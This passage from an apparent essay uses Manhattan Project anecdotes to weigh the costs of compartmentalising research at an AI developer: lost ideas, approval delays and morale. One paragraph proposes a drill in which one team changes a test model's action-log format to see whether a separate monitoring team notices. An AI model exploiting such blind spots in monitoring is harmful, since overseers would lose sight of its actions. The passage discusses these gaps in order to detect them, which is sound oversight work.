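| Time spent on approvals | How long requests wait, how many people cannot work meanwhile, and the approvers' hours | People stop asking if they expect a refusal |

Somebody has to see into every compartment to find duplicated work. Software could compare the settings of finished experiments and report only the number of matches. This would reveal little about either project, but it would come too late to avoid wasting computing time. An earlier warning would save more, but one team would learn what another was trying.

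Ideas lost to compartments leave no such record. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman visited research groups in Chicago and asked each to explain a problem. One group had spent three months on a problem, and his suggestion let them solve it in half an hour. The group could hardly have reported that compartments were delaying its work, because it didn't know an outsider would have the answer.

A developer that plans to brief 20 teams on a restricted technique could estimate this kind of loss with a small trial. It could brief ten randomly chosen teams now and the other ten two months later, then compare their progress in between. Random selection would avoid the problem with Feynman's computing team, whose supervisor and methods changed at the same time as its knowledge. With so few teams, though, the developer could distinguish only a large effect from chance.

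Serious hazards are too rare to count over a few months, so the developer would have to test whether its staff can find them. For example, on a system that does no real work, the developer could have one team change the format of a test model's action logs while a monitoring team in another compartment still relies on the old format. It could then time how long it takes anyone to notice the mismatch.

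The developer could keep answers to a morale survey anonymous by combining those from several small compartments. It should survey technicians and support staff as well as researchers, since Groves and Oppenheimer's compromise over the colloquium left out people such as those on the computing team.

The time lost to approvals is the easiest burden to measure, because the crossing log already records each request. Suppose employees make 40 requests a week, each request waits two working days on average, and a quarter of the requesters can do no useful work while they wait. The company loses 20 working days a week, equal to the time of four full-time researchers. If each review takes half an hour, the approvers spend only 20 hours a week on them. Adding a second approver who halved the wait would take five working days of staff time a week and save ten.

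Decisions also take longer when more people must agree. The colonel at Oak Ridge could decide alone and took five minutes. Any one of four wartime agencies could have a patent application made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would lift an individual secrecy order early. That took two to six months, and one official wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe".

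Official waiting times can also make a barrier look less burdensome than it is if people bypass it. After the war, the Los Alamos employee who decided which documents to declassify grew tired of fetching them from a guarded vault, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened them all by guessing a single combination, the first six digits of the mathematical constant *e*. A developer that counted only requests to a vault like this one would see them fall, and might conclude that the barrier had become less burdensome.
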